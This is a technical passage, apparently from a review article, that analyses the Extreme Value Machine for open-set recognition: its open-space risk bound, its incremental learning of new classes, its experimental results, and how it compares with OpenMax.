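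The derivation doesn't use extreme value theory. The same argument works for a Gaussian or Laplacian curve around each point, or for a nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects inputs beyond a fixed distance. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) likewise describes limiting the distance to the nearest neighbours or class centres as a natural way to address open-space risk.

Weibull fits don't guarantee a bounded acceptance region either. Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that the $P_I$-SVM, which fits a Weibull distribution to SVM scores, can accept an unbounded region if the constant term of its Gaussian-kernel SVM lies in the range of scores used for the fit. The W-SVM's region is bounded, but they attribute this to its one-class SVM, not its Weibull fits. They attribute the EVM's bounded region to its use of CAP models.

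### How large a finite region can be

A finite region can still be enormous. In the isolated-class problem, for example, if all the other classes move ten times as far away, the acceptance radius grows tenfold. On data with 16 features, this multiplies the volume of the ball by $10^{16}$ without violating the bound.

A few points can account for most of the total volume. Suppose an EVM stores 15,000 points with 16 features, and one of them has twice the acceptance radius of the rest. Its ball has $2^{16}=65{,}536$ times the volume of any other, which is more than all the others combined.

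The risk ratio also depends on the distance $r$ from a training point at which open space begins, and the theory does not specify this distance. The EVM has zero risk if no acceptance radius is larger than $r$. Suppose $r=1$ and two stored points have the same Weibull shape, but one has ten times the scale of the other because its class is isolated. Their radii keep the ratio of ten to one at every threshold, so a threshold high enough to cut the larger radius to 1 cuts the smaller one to 0.1. If the smaller-scale point is the one from the earlier worked example, it rejects a new member of its own class at distance 0.5, even though it gives that member an inclusion probability of 0.9999. Bendale and Boult warned about this loss of generalisation.

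With thousands of features, the ratio is almost always close to 0 or 1. The first ImageNet batch, for example, has 64,817 training points in 4,096 dimensions. Assuming Euclidean distance for simplicity, if a single acceptance radius is 1% larger than $r$, its ball has about $5\times10^{17}$ times the volume of a ball of radius $r$. The balls of radius $r$ around all the training points have negligible total volume by comparison, so the risk is within a trillionth of 1. If every radius is at most $r$, the risk is 0. A developer therefore could not use this measure to compare two reasonable models.

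Even a small accepted volume would not imply a low error rate. If unknown inputs have the probability density $q$ in feature space, the EVM wrongly accepts a share

$$\int_{A_\delta}q(x)\,dx$$

of them. The bound limits the size of $A_\delta$ but, like the risk formula, ignores $q$. An unknown class whose members all fall close to known training points would be accepted every time, even by a classifier with zero open-space risk. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that open-space risk is often difficult to analyse quantitatively because the unknown classes are absent in training.

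### Cones under cosine distance

The derivation used Euclidean balls, but on ImageNet Rudd and colleagues used cosine distance, which ignores a vector's length. If the EVM accepts a feature vector $x'$, it also accepts every positive multiple of it, such as $1000x'$. The set of vectors within cosine distance $r$ of a stored point is a cone with its tip at the origin and half-angle $\arccos(1-r)$.

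| Acceptance radius in cosine distance | Half-angle of the cone |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26° |
| 0.5 | 60° |
| 1.0 | 90°, a half-space |
| 2.0 | 180°, the whole space |

Any cone with a positive angle has infinite volume, so in the raw feature space the accepted volume grows like $r_o^{\,d}$ and the risk ratio tends to 1, as it does for the linear SVM. The EVM that Rudd and colleagues ran on ImageNet therefore does not have bounded open-space risk in that space.

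It is unclear how wide the cones were. Rudd and colleagues report fitted scales close to 1 on ImageNet, and they searched only thresholds below $1/e$, where the acceptance radius is larger than the scale. Taken literally, this means each cone would be about as wide as a half-space or wider. But a fitted scale cannot exceed the largest margin in the fit, and each margin is half a cosine distance, which reaches 1 only if two vectors point in opposite directions. Their software may have rescaled the distances before fitting.

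Scaling every feature vector to length 1 leaves cosine distances unchanged and restores the bound, but the bound then holds for every classifier, including one that never rejects anything. The scaled inputs all lie on the surface of a sphere, where the EVM accepts a finite set of caps. These caps have finite area, but so does any other region a classifier could accept, because the area of the whole sphere is finite.

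In high dimensions, the share of the sphere that a classifier accepts is a misleading guide to how often it will accept unknown images. A cap with a half-angle of 60° covers less than one part in $10^{255}$ of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, because nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. This would be reassuring if the features of unknown images pointed in random directions. There is no reason to expect them to, because a trained network computes features from shapes and textures that known and unknown objects share.

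### From features back to inputs

A bound in feature space also does little to limit which inputs the classifier accepts. AlexNet reduces about 150,000 pixel values to 4,096 features, so very different images can have nearly the same features. An EVM that accepts one of these images also accepts the others.

Bendale and Boult address the simpler case where a linear map produces the features. They state in their second theorem that managing open-space risk after the map also manages it in the original space. If the map drops dimensions, their proof multiplies the accepted volume by $2r_o$ for each dropped dimension. A risk of zero stays zero, but they caution that a nonzero risk may grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions.

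Even a guarantee of zero risk is weaker than it seems, because the map can send an open point to the same place as a training point. Suppose the original space has two features and the map keeps only the first. A classifier trained on the point (0, 0) that accepts first features between −1 and 1 also accepts (0, 1000), because the accepted interval corresponds to an infinite strip in the original space. The theorem avoids this contradiction by defining open space after the map as the images of all the original open points. The point (0, 1000) is open and maps to 0, as the training point does, so 0 counts as open. If $S_o$ is large enough, almost everything counts as open after the map, and a classifier with zero risk can accept very little.

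Hein and colleagues' argument about distant inputs also applies to the hidden features of ReLU networks, even though these networks are not linear. Far enough along a straight line from the origin, each feature is a linear function of the distance $t$ from the origin, so the feature vector has the form $a+tb$. If $b$ is not zero, the vector's direction approaches that of $b$. If that direction lies inside one of the EVM's cones, the EVM accepts every sufficiently distant input on the line. With Euclidean distance, the features would eventually leave every ball and the EVM would reject the input. Photographs cannot be arbitrarily distant because their pixel values are bounded, but other kinds of data may have no natural limits.

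*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that the ball-shaped definition, with scores falling in all directions from known data, suits only a few shallow models. It instead defines open space for a neural network as the points within the region labeled as a given class that have lower activations than any known training example, allowing for a small tolerance. This definition is easier to apply to a network, but it excludes distant inputs with very high activations, which were the original reason for measuring open-space risk.

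### When the features are bounded anyway

Boult's laboratory has since stopped treating bounded risk as a requirement. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, by Mohsen Jafarzadeh, Boult and others, notes that earlier definitions of open-set and open-world recognition, including the one in the EVM paper, all required provably bounded open-space risk. Its new definitions simply assume that the risk is bounded. If a network normalises its features to a fixed length, the features lie in a bounded region, so almost any algorithm can be said to have bounded risk.

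The supplement contains a short proof with somewhat different assumptions. It runs as follows:

1. Each input value lies in a fixed range, as pixel values do.
2. The network combines finitely many bounded activation functions, so each feature lies between some limits $L$ and $U$.
3. Take any classifier of these features. Define a new one that gives the same answers inside the box $[L,U]^d$ and answers "unknown" outside it.
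4. The new classifier accepts at most the volume of the box, which is finite.

The theorem as stated excludes most modern image networks because they use ReLUs, which are unbounded. It extends easily to ReLU networks whose inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, because these networks are continuous and a continuous function on such a set has bounded outputs. Normalising the features to length 1 also bounds them, even when the inputs are unbounded.

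Every real input produces features inside the box, so the new classifier gives the same answers as the old one. Adding the box therefore gives bounded open-space risk even to a softmax classifier that labels every image as one of its known classes and rejects nothing. The proof shows how weak the requirement is, and meeting it this way does not make the classifier any safer.

Unlike the box, the EVM lets the developer make the accepted region as small as desired. Raising the threshold $\delta$ shrinks all the balls, and their radii approach zero as $\delta$ approaches 1. Bendale and Boult's theorem describes this control over the accepted region. But any score that falls to zero with distance from stored points gives the same control, so it is no reason to prefer the EVM to simpler distance-based methods.

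Jafarzadeh and colleagues add a more practical objection. Citing earlier work from the same laboratory, they write that overlap between the deep features of known and unknown inputs is at least as big a problem as features far from the data. Suppose that 30% of unknown inputs have features distributed exactly like those of known inputs, and the rest lie far away. A rejection rule that accepts 95% of known inputs must then accept 95% of the overlapping unknowns, or 28.5% of all unknowns. Even an EVM with a perfect bound on distant inputs would make this error, and reducing it would require different features.

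Their supplementary results are consistent with this view. They scored systems on the whole process of detecting unknown images, grouping them into new classes and learning those classes. In all 28 comparisons, systems that detected unknowns from softmax probabilities scored higher than matching systems that used the EVM for detection. This is weak evidence that softmax is the better detector, because the score also depends on the later steps and most of the gaps with 5 or 10 unknown classes were smaller than the variation between runs. But if distant features had been the main difficulty, the EVM should have had a clear advantage.

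### After new classes arrive

The bound still formally holds when classes are added, because each new class adds finitely many balls and the union remains finite. However, the radii of the old balls depend on the other-class points that existed when the EVM fitted them.

In the worked example, the nearest other-class points lie between 2.0 and 2.8 from $x_i$, and the acceptance radius at $\delta=0.5$ is 1.22. If five points of a new class appear at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the old model gives the nearest of them an inclusion probability of 0.90. Refitting $x_i$ with the new points halves its scale and reduces its radius to 0.61. Both the old and refitted balls satisfy the bound, although with 16 features the old one has 65,536 times the volume.

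The risk ratio may even improve when the old model isn't updated. If open space means the part of $S_o$ far from every training example, the area around the new points stops being open once they have labels. The old ball's coverage of that area then no longer counts towards open-space risk, although it can now cause the model to confuse two known classes. Bendale and Boult's definition of open-world recognition allows this because it requires each new recognition function to manage open-space risk but doesn't require the old ones to be revised.

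The accepted region can be finite after every update and still have no fixed limit over the system's lifetime. If each new class adds at least a fixed minimum of accepted volume and the old balls do not shrink, the total grows without limit as classes are added. In a bounded feature space, it can grow only until little room remains for unknown classes.

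## Adding new classes after training

Rudd and colleagues designed the EVM for open-world recognition, so a developer can add a class without training the whole model again. For a new batch of labelled data, the update has four steps:

1. Run the new inputs through the same neural network as before to get their features.
2. For each new point, compute the distances to the other-class points among the stored extreme vectors and the rest of the batch.
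3. Halve the $\tau$ smallest distances and fit a Weibull distribution to them.
4. Rerun the reduction on each class that received data, using its old extreme vectors and its new points together.

Rudd and colleagues recommend adding data in batches, because a batch gives each fit a richer sample of other-class points than a single new input. They also note that a new class can affect older models, but the procedure fits curves only for the new points. An older point's acceptance radius can therefore remain too large after a new class appears nearby.

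The update needs a label for every new point, so in practice a person has to look at each one. It also needs a frozen feature extractor. If the developer retrains the network, every image gets a new feature vector, and distances between old and new vectors are no longer meaningful. The developer would then have to recompute the features of all the old images and fit the EVM from scratch. But if the network stays frozen, the EVM cannot separate two new classes that have nearly the same features. Finally, the update needs the stored vectors, because they are the only remaining record of the old classes.

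### How discarded points enlarge the margins

The reduction keeps enough points to cover each class, but later fits cannot use the discarded points as other-class points. The margins of a new class can therefore be too large.

With Euclidean distance, there is a limit to the error in the nearest margin. Let $z$ be a new point and $x_j$ its nearest other-class point in the full training data. Suppose the reduction discarded $x_j$ because a kept point $x_i$ covered it. Then $x_j$ lies within the cover radius $r_i(\varsigma)$, the acceptance radius of $x_i$ at the cover threshold. By the triangle inequality,

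$$\lVert z-x_i\rVert\le\lVert z-x_j\rVert+\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\le\lVert z-x_j\rVert+r_i(\varsigma).$$

The nearest kept point is at least as close as $x_i$. If $m$ is the correct nearest margin and $\tilde m$ is the one that the update computes, halving the distances gives

$$0\le\tilde m-m\le\tfrac12\,r_i(\varsigma).$$

The cover radius in the earlier worked example is 1.22 at $\varsigma=0.5$, so the nearest margin there can be at most 0.61 too large.

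The other margins in the tail have no such limit, because one kept point may replace many discarded ones. In the earlier example of six points on a line, the reduction kept 1, 3 and 10 and discarded 0, 2 and 4. Suppose the first point of a new class appears at −2, no other classes are nearby, and the tail size is 3.

| | Fit to all six old points | Fit to the three kept points |
|---|---|---|
| Three smallest margins | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.5, 2.5, 6.0 |
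| Fitted shape $\kappa$ | 4.23 | 1.86 |
| Fitted scale $\lambda$ | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Acceptance radius at $\delta=0.5$ | 1.52 | 3.11 |
| Inclusion probability at −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The nearest margin is 0.5 too large, which is within the limit, but the third is 4.0 too large. The acceptance radius doubles and now extends past the old class's training points at 0 and 1.

This can change an input's label. With all the old points in the model, an input at −0.5 has an inclusion probability of 0.9999 for the old class and 0.52 for the new class. After the reduction, the probabilities are 0.005 for the old class and 0.84 for the new class, so the EVM assigns the input to the new class. The reduction shrank the old class's region, and the update then expanded the new class into the gap.

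A developer could limit the error in every margin by counting each kept point once for every training point it represents. Each distance in the tail would then be off by at most the largest cover radius. But the repeated values would make the fitted curves too steep, and in the line example all three margins would be 1.5, so the fit would fail.

If a class receives more data later, the next reduction may discard $x_i$ because another point covers it. The point $x_j$, which $x_i$ had covered, may then be up to two cover radii from its nearest kept representative, and further reductions can increase that distance.

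For cosine distance, the limit applies to square roots, because the square root of the cosine distance is proportional to the Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1:

$$\sqrt{d_C(z,x_i)}\le\sqrt{d_C(z,x_j)}+\sqrt{r_i(\varsigma)}.$$

This allows larger errors. If the nearest discarded point is at cosine distance 0.5 and the cover radius is 0.1, the nearest kept point could be at 1.05, and the margin could rise from 0.25 to 0.52.

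### The ImageNet experiment

Rudd and colleagues tested the update with Bendale and Boult's protocol for open-world recognition. They first trained the EVM on 50 ImageNet classes, then added 50 more at a time until it covered 200. At each of the four stages, the test included images from the known classes and from 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 unknown ones. They used deep features from AlexNet instead of the hand-designed image features in Bendale and Boult's experiments.

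The main competitor was NNO, which stores one mean per class. Rudd and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds of both methods by cross-class validation on the first 50 classes. Each method used the distance that suited it, cosine for the EVM and Euclidean for NNO. With cosine distance, NNO rejected almost every test image.

The EVM scored well above NNO in both accuracy and F1 at every stage and with every number of unknown classes. Its accuracy rose as the number of classes grew, which Rudd and colleagues attribute to its ability to reject. But accuracy counts correct rejections, so with 50 known and 200 unknown classes of equal size, a classifier that rejects everything would be right 80% of the time. That classifier would recognise no known images and have an F1 of zero, so the EVM's lead in F1 is better evidence.

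The experiment did not include OpenMax or a threshold on softmax probabilities, so it shows only that the EVM beat a much simpler model of each class. It also did not include an EVM retrained on all the data, which would have shown how much accuracy the EVM lost by discarding points. The loss could have been substantial because the tuned tail size was very large. When the second batch arrived, the model had about 80,000 points from other classes to compare with a new image, instead of the 128,000 it would have had if it had kept everything. The tail of 33,998 points therefore covered about 43% of those points instead of 27%, and it reached farther from the new image.

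Boult's own laboratory later called this evaluation fundamentally flawed, giving two reasons in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*. One is that the feature extractor had been trained on ImageNet images of all the classes, including those the test treated as unknown, so its features already separated these classes and made them easier to reject and to add. NNO used the same features, so this doesn't explain the EVM's lead, but both methods would probably do worse on classes the extractor had never seen.

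The other reason is that the system received labels for all the new images, including those it would have mistaken for known classes. In real use, a person would label only the rejected images. The new class would then lack the examples that most resemble known classes, and the EVM would tend to keep mistaking similar images for those classes.

Self-supervised training avoids part of the first problem because the network learns from images without class labels. *Self-Supervised Features Improve Open-World Learning* (2021) describes two incremental systems built on features learned this way. One fits EVMs directly to the fixed features. The other first passes the features through a small two-layer network, which adapts to the new labels at each step. Both outperformed earlier incremental methods.

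### Refitting only the affected vectors

Koch and colleagues developed an incremental EVM that also updates old models. It stores one more number with each extreme vector, the distance to the farthest other-class point in its tail. When a new point arrives, the program computes its distance to every extreme vector and refits a vector's Weibull model only if the point lies within that vector's stored distance.

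In the worked example, the five nearest other-class points lie at distances from 2.0 to 2.8, so the tail radius is 2.8. A new other-class point at 3.0 changes nothing. One at 2.1 replaces the point at 2.8 in the tail, and the program refits the curve to the five smallest distances. The tail radius is much larger than the acceptance radius of 1.22, so a new point can trigger a refit even if the vector would have rejected it.

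If the model keeps every training point, this update gives exactly the same result as full retraining. A vector's curve depends only on its $\tau$ nearest other-class points. These stay the same when a new point falls outside the tail radius, so the old curve is still correct. A new point inside the radius replaces the farthest of them, and the refit uses the updated set. New points get their own curves from the complete data, as in full retraining.

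The equivalence no longer holds once the reduction discards points, because new points get margins that are too large, as in the original update. Old vectors can have more accurate margins if the program stores their full lists of tail distances, since these lists still include points that the model has discarded. With $\tau=75$, the lists take little memory compared with the 1,024 features per image in one of Koch and colleagues' experiments. At the ImageNet tail size, they would take about eight times as much memory as the 4,096 features per image.

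Koch and colleagues kept all points and measured how often refits were necessary on a subset of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The table shows the percentage of stored vectors that needed a refit after each batch.

| Tail size $\tau$ | Batch of 5 | Batch of 25 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.68 | 5.15 | 9.63 | 21.19 |
| 25 | 2.44 | 10.81 | 19.26 | 32.54 | 58.05 |
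| 100 | 8.93 | 33.29 | 51.55 | 72.22 | 93.04 |
| 250 | 20.17 | 59.83 | 79.40 | 93.42 | 99.51 |

The program can skip almost all the refits when batches and tails are small, but almost none when the batch size and tail size are both 250. This is expected if new points are distributed like the old ones. The chance that one new point falls inside a vector's tail radius is then roughly $\tau$ divided by the number of other-class points, and a larger batch makes it more likely that at least one does.

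The same reasoning suggests that the rule would have avoided almost no refits in the ImageNet experiment. The tail covered more than half of the other-class points in the first batch, so each new image would have had a more than 50% chance of falling inside any given tail. After ten new images, fewer than one vector in a thousand would not have needed a refit.

### Results on photographs, faces and handwriting

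Koch and colleagues tested their method with two protocols. The first starts with only two classes, and each later batch adds one new class along with more examples of the earlier ones. They consider this more realistic than starting with a large initial training set, because developers often don't know the conditions in which a new system will operate.

Koch and colleagues applied this protocol to CIFAR-100, with 50 of its 100 classes as known and batches of 24 images. The test set stayed the same throughout, and classes that the model had not yet learned counted as unknown. Openness therefore fell from 80% at the start to 18% once the model had learned all 50 known classes. Training then continued for about the same number of batches without new classes. The features came from a network trained on ImageNet and then on a training split of CIFAR-100. They do not state whether this split excluded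 the unknown classes, so the objection to the ImageNet experiment may apply here too.

Koch and colleagues measured the detection and identification rate, which is the share of known test images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. They reported it at fixed values of the false alarm rate, the share of unknown images that the classifier accepts. They derived the threshold for each value from the evaluated data, which a deployed system cannot do.

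For the first 250 training images, all the EVM variants performed about equally well, with a detection and identification rate of about 95% at a false alarm rate of 10%. After that, the versions with weighted K-set cover and ten vectors per class did clearly better than the other variants at false alarm rates of 10% and 1%, and also outperformed the nearest-neighbour baselines. Koch and colleagues report an improvement in recognition of about 12%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which matters most when accepting an unknown is a serious error, all the methods performed similarly.

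This improvement came from the reduction, since partial refitting only reproduces the curves that full retraining would give. Storing 50 vectors per class instead of ten gave worse results. Koch and colleagues suggest that a model with more stored data adapts less easily to new data. The tail size had almost no effect here, but Rudd and colleagues found that it dominated performance.

Each batch in the second protocol contains only classes not seen before. Koch and colleagues used this protocol on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures. The training set had 2,900 images of 1,680 people, split into ten batches of 168 people, with one or three images per person. Each image had 128 features, and the reduced models stored one vector per person.

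The incremental EVM trained 28 times as fast as the ordinary one, averaged over the batches. The advantage grew with the size of the model. For the last batch, the ordinary EVM took 27 seconds and the incremental one took 0.7 seconds, a factor of about 39.

Skipped refits may not explain all of this speed-up. Each batch had about 290 images, and the tail size was 75. On MNIST, a batch of 250 required refits for 93% of the vectors with a tail size of 100, and for 58% with a tail size of 25. Unless face features behave very differently, the program would have refitted many of the old vectors here too. Some of the gain may come from storing fewer vectors or from not rebuilding every tail, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

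The reduced models recognised faces about as well as the larger ones. However, the EVM had no clear advantage over a simple baseline, the open-set nearest-neighbour classifier, which rejects an input if its similarities to its two most similar classes are too close. This baseline performed about as well as the clustering-based C-EVM, except at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, where it did worse.

A third test used historical handwriting, with five pages from each of 720 writers. Koch and colleagues treated 30% of the writers as unknown and added the other 504 in nine batches. The network that computed the features was trained on separate pages, so this test avoids the problem of features trained on the unknown classes. The best EVM variant clustered the points of each class first, used partial refitting and did not reduce the model further. It matched the nearest-neighbour classifier, and both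 beat the ordinary EVM. Storing a single vector per writer did not improve the results.

On handwriting, tails of 5 or 10 worked best at a false alarm rate of 10%, but tail size mattered less at lower rates. The results across the three datasets therefore support partial refitting more for its speed than for its accuracy. The EVM variants clearly beat the nearest-neighbour classifier only on CIFAR-100.

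### Learning new classes without labels

A robot that meets new kinds of objects may have nobody to label them. Jafarzadeh and colleagues built systems that form new classes on their own. Each system collects the images it rejects until it has more than 250, then groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. A cluster becomes a new class only if it has at least 20 images and passes a check on how widely they are spread. The remaining images stay in memory for a later attempt.

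For this setting, Jafarzadeh and colleagues kept the EVM's distance multiplier at 0.45 for the original classes but used a larger one for new classes. A new cluster may have 10 to 100 times fewer images than an original class, so its curves have to reach farther to recognise new examples. They considered retraining every class after each addition the best solution in theory but too slow for many applications, so they accepted that the EVM would lose some accuracy on old classes.

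The test used all 1,000 ImageNet 2012 classes as known classes and drew its unknown classes from 166 ImageNet 2010 classes not among those 1,000, which removed the overlap in the earlier experiment. Each run had 2,500 known images and 2,500 unknown images from 5, 10, 25 or 50 classes. The score combines accuracy on known images with a measure of how well the new clusters match the true classes. The system gets no credit for an image if it mistakes known for unknown or the reverse.

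The table gives median scores over five runs for a system that used a single EVM for both known and new classes. The "no learning" system never added a class, and the last column shows the result with correct labels for new classes.

| Unknown classes | No learning | Learning without labels | Learning with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.597 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.558 | 0.643 |
| 25 | 0.337 | 0.465 | 0.580 |
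| 50 | 0.330 | 0.403 | 0.525 |

Learning without labels achieved between 38% and 67% of the gain that labels would have brought. Some of the shortfall arose because reasonable clusters did not match the official labels. For example, one system put tree trunks in one cluster and treetops in another, while the labels divide trees by species.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues compared seven such systems, which differed mainly in how they learned the new classes. The single EVM had the highest mean score with 5, 10 and 25 unknown classes. With 5, it scored 0.594, compared with 0.563 for a system that stored one mean per class. With 50 unknown classes, it came last at 0.404. The highest-scoring system with 50, at 0.442, used an ordinary linear classifier for the known classes and an EVM only for the new ones.

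The cluster check may have hurt more than it helped when there were many small classes. A simpler system without the check detected unknowns by softmax probability, learned them with an EVM, and scored 0.486 with 50 unknown classes.

### Intrusion detection and recent work

A classifier that can add classes is useful in network security because new kinds of attack keep appearing. In *Incremental Open Set Intrusion Recognition Using Extreme Value Machine*, Henrydoss, Cruz and colleagues (2017) tested the EVM on KDDCUP'99, a standard dataset of network connections. The EVM performed about as well as the W-SVM, as it had on letters, and it can also learn new classes incrementally. Henrydoss later developed a faster variant, the F-EVM, while working on an intrusion-recognition system.

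Incremental uses of the EVM seem to be rare in 2025 and 2026. Engelke and colleagues still describe it in their 2026 review, but as a method for detecting new classes, and they include Vignotto and Engelke's criticism of it. *Open Horizons* (2025) describes newer methods that combine rejection with incremental learning. One of these learns a normalised prototype, or representative vector, for each class and trains on generated synthetic classes so that it can reject unknown ones.

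Some applications still need systems that can add new classes after training. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) addresses ultrasonic metal welding, where a monitoring system has to notice a new type of fault and then learn it from a few examples. Its method looks for unknown faults in the hidden-layer features of a small neural network, and the developer has to tune which layer to use.

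## How the model differs from OpenMax

OpenMax comes from the same laboratory as the EVM, and both methods use Weibull curves to turn distances between feature vectors into probabilities. OpenMax measures how far a class's points lie from their mean, while the EVM measures how far each training point lies from other classes. One method can therefore accept an input that the other rejects.

### How OpenMax works

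OpenMax is added to a trained network and leaves its weights unchanged. It starts from an image's activation vector. Bendale and Boult use the class scores before softmax as this vector because related classes tend to score high together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales. A fooling image may get a high hammerhead score without raising those related scores, so its vector lies far from those of real hammerheads. Later versions, including the one in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, measure distances between deep features instead and use the class scores only in the final step.

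Preparing OpenMax takes three steps for each class:

1. Average the vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Compute the distance from each of these vectors to the mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, including its location parameter, to the $\eta$ largest distances.

The fitted distribution function $W(d)$ is the outlier probability. It is near 0 at distances typical of the class and near 1 well beyond them.

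For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top $\alpha$. Let $f_i$ be the score of the class in rank $i$, and $d_i$ the distance from the input to that class's mean. The revised scores, and the score of an added "unknown" output, are

$$\hat f_i=w_i f_i,\qquad w_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,W_i(d_i),\qquad \hat f_0=\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha}(1-w_i)f_i.$$

The unknown output's score, $\hat f_0$, is the total amount subtracted from the top classes' scores. Softmax then converts all the scores, including $\hat f_0$, into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown output has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

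Suppose a three-class network gives an input scores of 10, 6 and 2, and $\alpha=3$. The table shows the result if the input has the same outlier probability for every class.

| Outlier probability | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

The formula for $w_i$ follows the description in Bendale and Boult's text. Their printed formula has $\exp[-(d/\lambda)^\kappa]$ in place of $W$, which would reverse the method, since an input at the class mean would lose most of its score and a distant one would keep it. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) also describes the factor as using the Weibull distribution function.

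Because OpenMax multiplies scores, its output depends on their actual values, while softmax depends only on the gaps between them. Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the example leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But OpenMax then accepts the input as class 1 with probability 0.75, even when the outlier probability is 1, because a score of zero leaves nothing to transfer to the unknown output. Real networks may stay well away from this extreme. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the winning scores average about 9 for known images and 8 for unknown ones.

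### The two methods side by side

| | OpenMax | EVM |
|---|---|---|
| Distances in the fit | From a class's own points to their mean | Half the distances from one point to other-class points |
| Values kept | The $\eta$ largest | The $\tau$ smallest |
| Weibull models | One per class | One per training point |
| Source of the label | The network's scores, after revision | The highest inclusion probability |
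| How it answers "unknown" | An added output wins, or the top probability is too low | Every class scores below $\delta$ |
| Sum of the outputs | 1, including the unknown output | Not fixed |
| Stored data | One mean and three Weibull parameters per class | All training points or the extreme vectors, with two parameters each |
| Settings to tune | $\eta$, $\alpha$, a probability threshold and, in later versions, a distance multiplier | $\tau$, $\delta$ and, optionally, $k$, $\varsigma$ and a distance multiplier |
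| Needs for a new class | A new network output, a mean and one fit | A fit for each new point, and ideally refits of nearby old ones |

OpenMax measures distances to the class means only for the classes that the network ranks highest, and it can use these distances to overrule the network's first choice. The EVM ignores the network's scores and chooses a class from distances alone. Rabinowitz and colleagues criticise both methods for ignoring the weights that turn deep features into class scores. Both distance models do ignore these weights, but the scores that OpenMax revises depend on them.

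*Adversarial Robustness* (2017) notes that OpenMax, like softmax, makes its probabilities sum to one. If an input lies between two known classes and their revised scores are equal, neither class can have a probability above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 rejects the input. The EVM's probabilities don't have to sum to one. In the earlier worked example, the inclusion probability halfway to the nearest other-class point is 0.90. If that other point has a similar model, both classes score 0.90 and the EVM accepts the input.

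Extreme value theory supports OpenMax's fit less than the EVM's, because OpenMax fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances instead of the smallest. The theory predicts that values above a high cutoff follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which matches an ordinary Weibull curve starting at the cutoff only when the Weibull shape parameter is 1.

OpenMax's settings are also no easier to choose on principle than the EVM's. Bendale and Boult chose $\eta=20$ and $\alpha=10$ for ImageNet. Larger tails rejected more unknown and fooling images but also more images from known classes. They recommend choosing the settings with a sample of open-set images, so the choice depends on which unknowns the developer can collect. *Large-Scale Evaluation* used deep features and cosine distance, and its search picked tail sizes from 250 to 1,000. An ImageNet class has only about 1,000 to 1,300 training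 images, so the largest tails contained most of a class. The EVM's tail on ImageNet had the same problem.

The distance multipliers in that evaluation were above 1 for OpenMax (1.5 to 2.3) and below 1 for the EVM (0.2 to 0.7). *Large-Scale Evaluation* explains that distances within a class have to grow and distances between classes have to shrink to match new data. One likely cause is that both methods were fitted to the images that trained the network, whose features may be more tightly clustered than those of new images. However, the search tried only multipliers of at least 1.5 for OpenMax and at most 1 for the EVM, so it could not have found the opposite pattern.

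Bendale and Boult point out that cosine distance alone doesn't exclude points that are far away at a similar angle, so they combined it with Euclidean distance in OpenMax. Versions of OpenMax that use only cosine distance lack this protection, as did the EVM on ImageNet, where it also used only cosine distance.

Adding a class to OpenMax requires a new output in the network, and therefore some training. In the original version, the new output also lengthens every activation vector, so all the means and Weibull fits have to be recomputed. If OpenMax uses frozen deep features instead, the old means and fits can stay, because each depends only on its own class. The EVM needs no new network output, but a new class can make the margins it has already fitted too large.

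### What each method assumes

OpenMax assumes that a class's spread around its mean predicts where the class ends, while the EVM assumes that the distances between known classes predict where unknown classes lie. *Large-Scale Evaluation* makes a similar comparison and suggests that the EVM's assumption may be too demanding in general. Neither assumption follows from extreme value theory, which describes the tail of a sample but does not determine which sample is informative about unknown classes. Four simple cases show where each assumption holds or fails.

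### One class in two clusters

Suppose a class has one cluster of points at −5 and another at +5 on a line, with other classes at −9 and +9. A new input is at 0, where there are no training points.

The class mean is 0, so OpenMax gives the input an outlier probability of zero. By this measure, the middle of the gap is more typical of the class than any of its members. The network's scores don't correct this, because a linear output layer can separate the three classes by assigning everything between −7 and +7, including 0, to the middle one.

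Each point at −5 or +5 is about 4 from the nearest other class, so its EVM margin is about 2. The EVM rejects the input because it is 5 away from these points, outside their margins.

This result depends on a small tail size $\tau$. Suppose the other two classes have five points each, spaced 0.1 apart, with one class centred on −9 and the other on +9. With $\tau=5$, the fit for a point at −5 uses only the nearer class, and the acceptance radius is about 2. With $\tau=10$, the fit also uses the points near +9, which add margins of about 7. The Weibull shape falls to about 1.9, the scale rises to about 5.1, and the inclusion probability at 0 becomes 0.38. The EVM would then accept the input at any threshold that Rudd and colleagues considered for ImageNet, the highest of which was 0.3.

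Rejecting the input is right only if the class itself has a gap. If the class extends continuously from −5 to +5 and the training data happen to miss the middle, OpenMax gives the better answer.

Bendale and Boult call one mean per class a first approximation and suggest using several as an extension. They argue that one may be enough if the network has learned to produce similar scores for different views of an object. But they note that a baseball on a desk may raise the scores of different related classes than one in a pitcher's hand.

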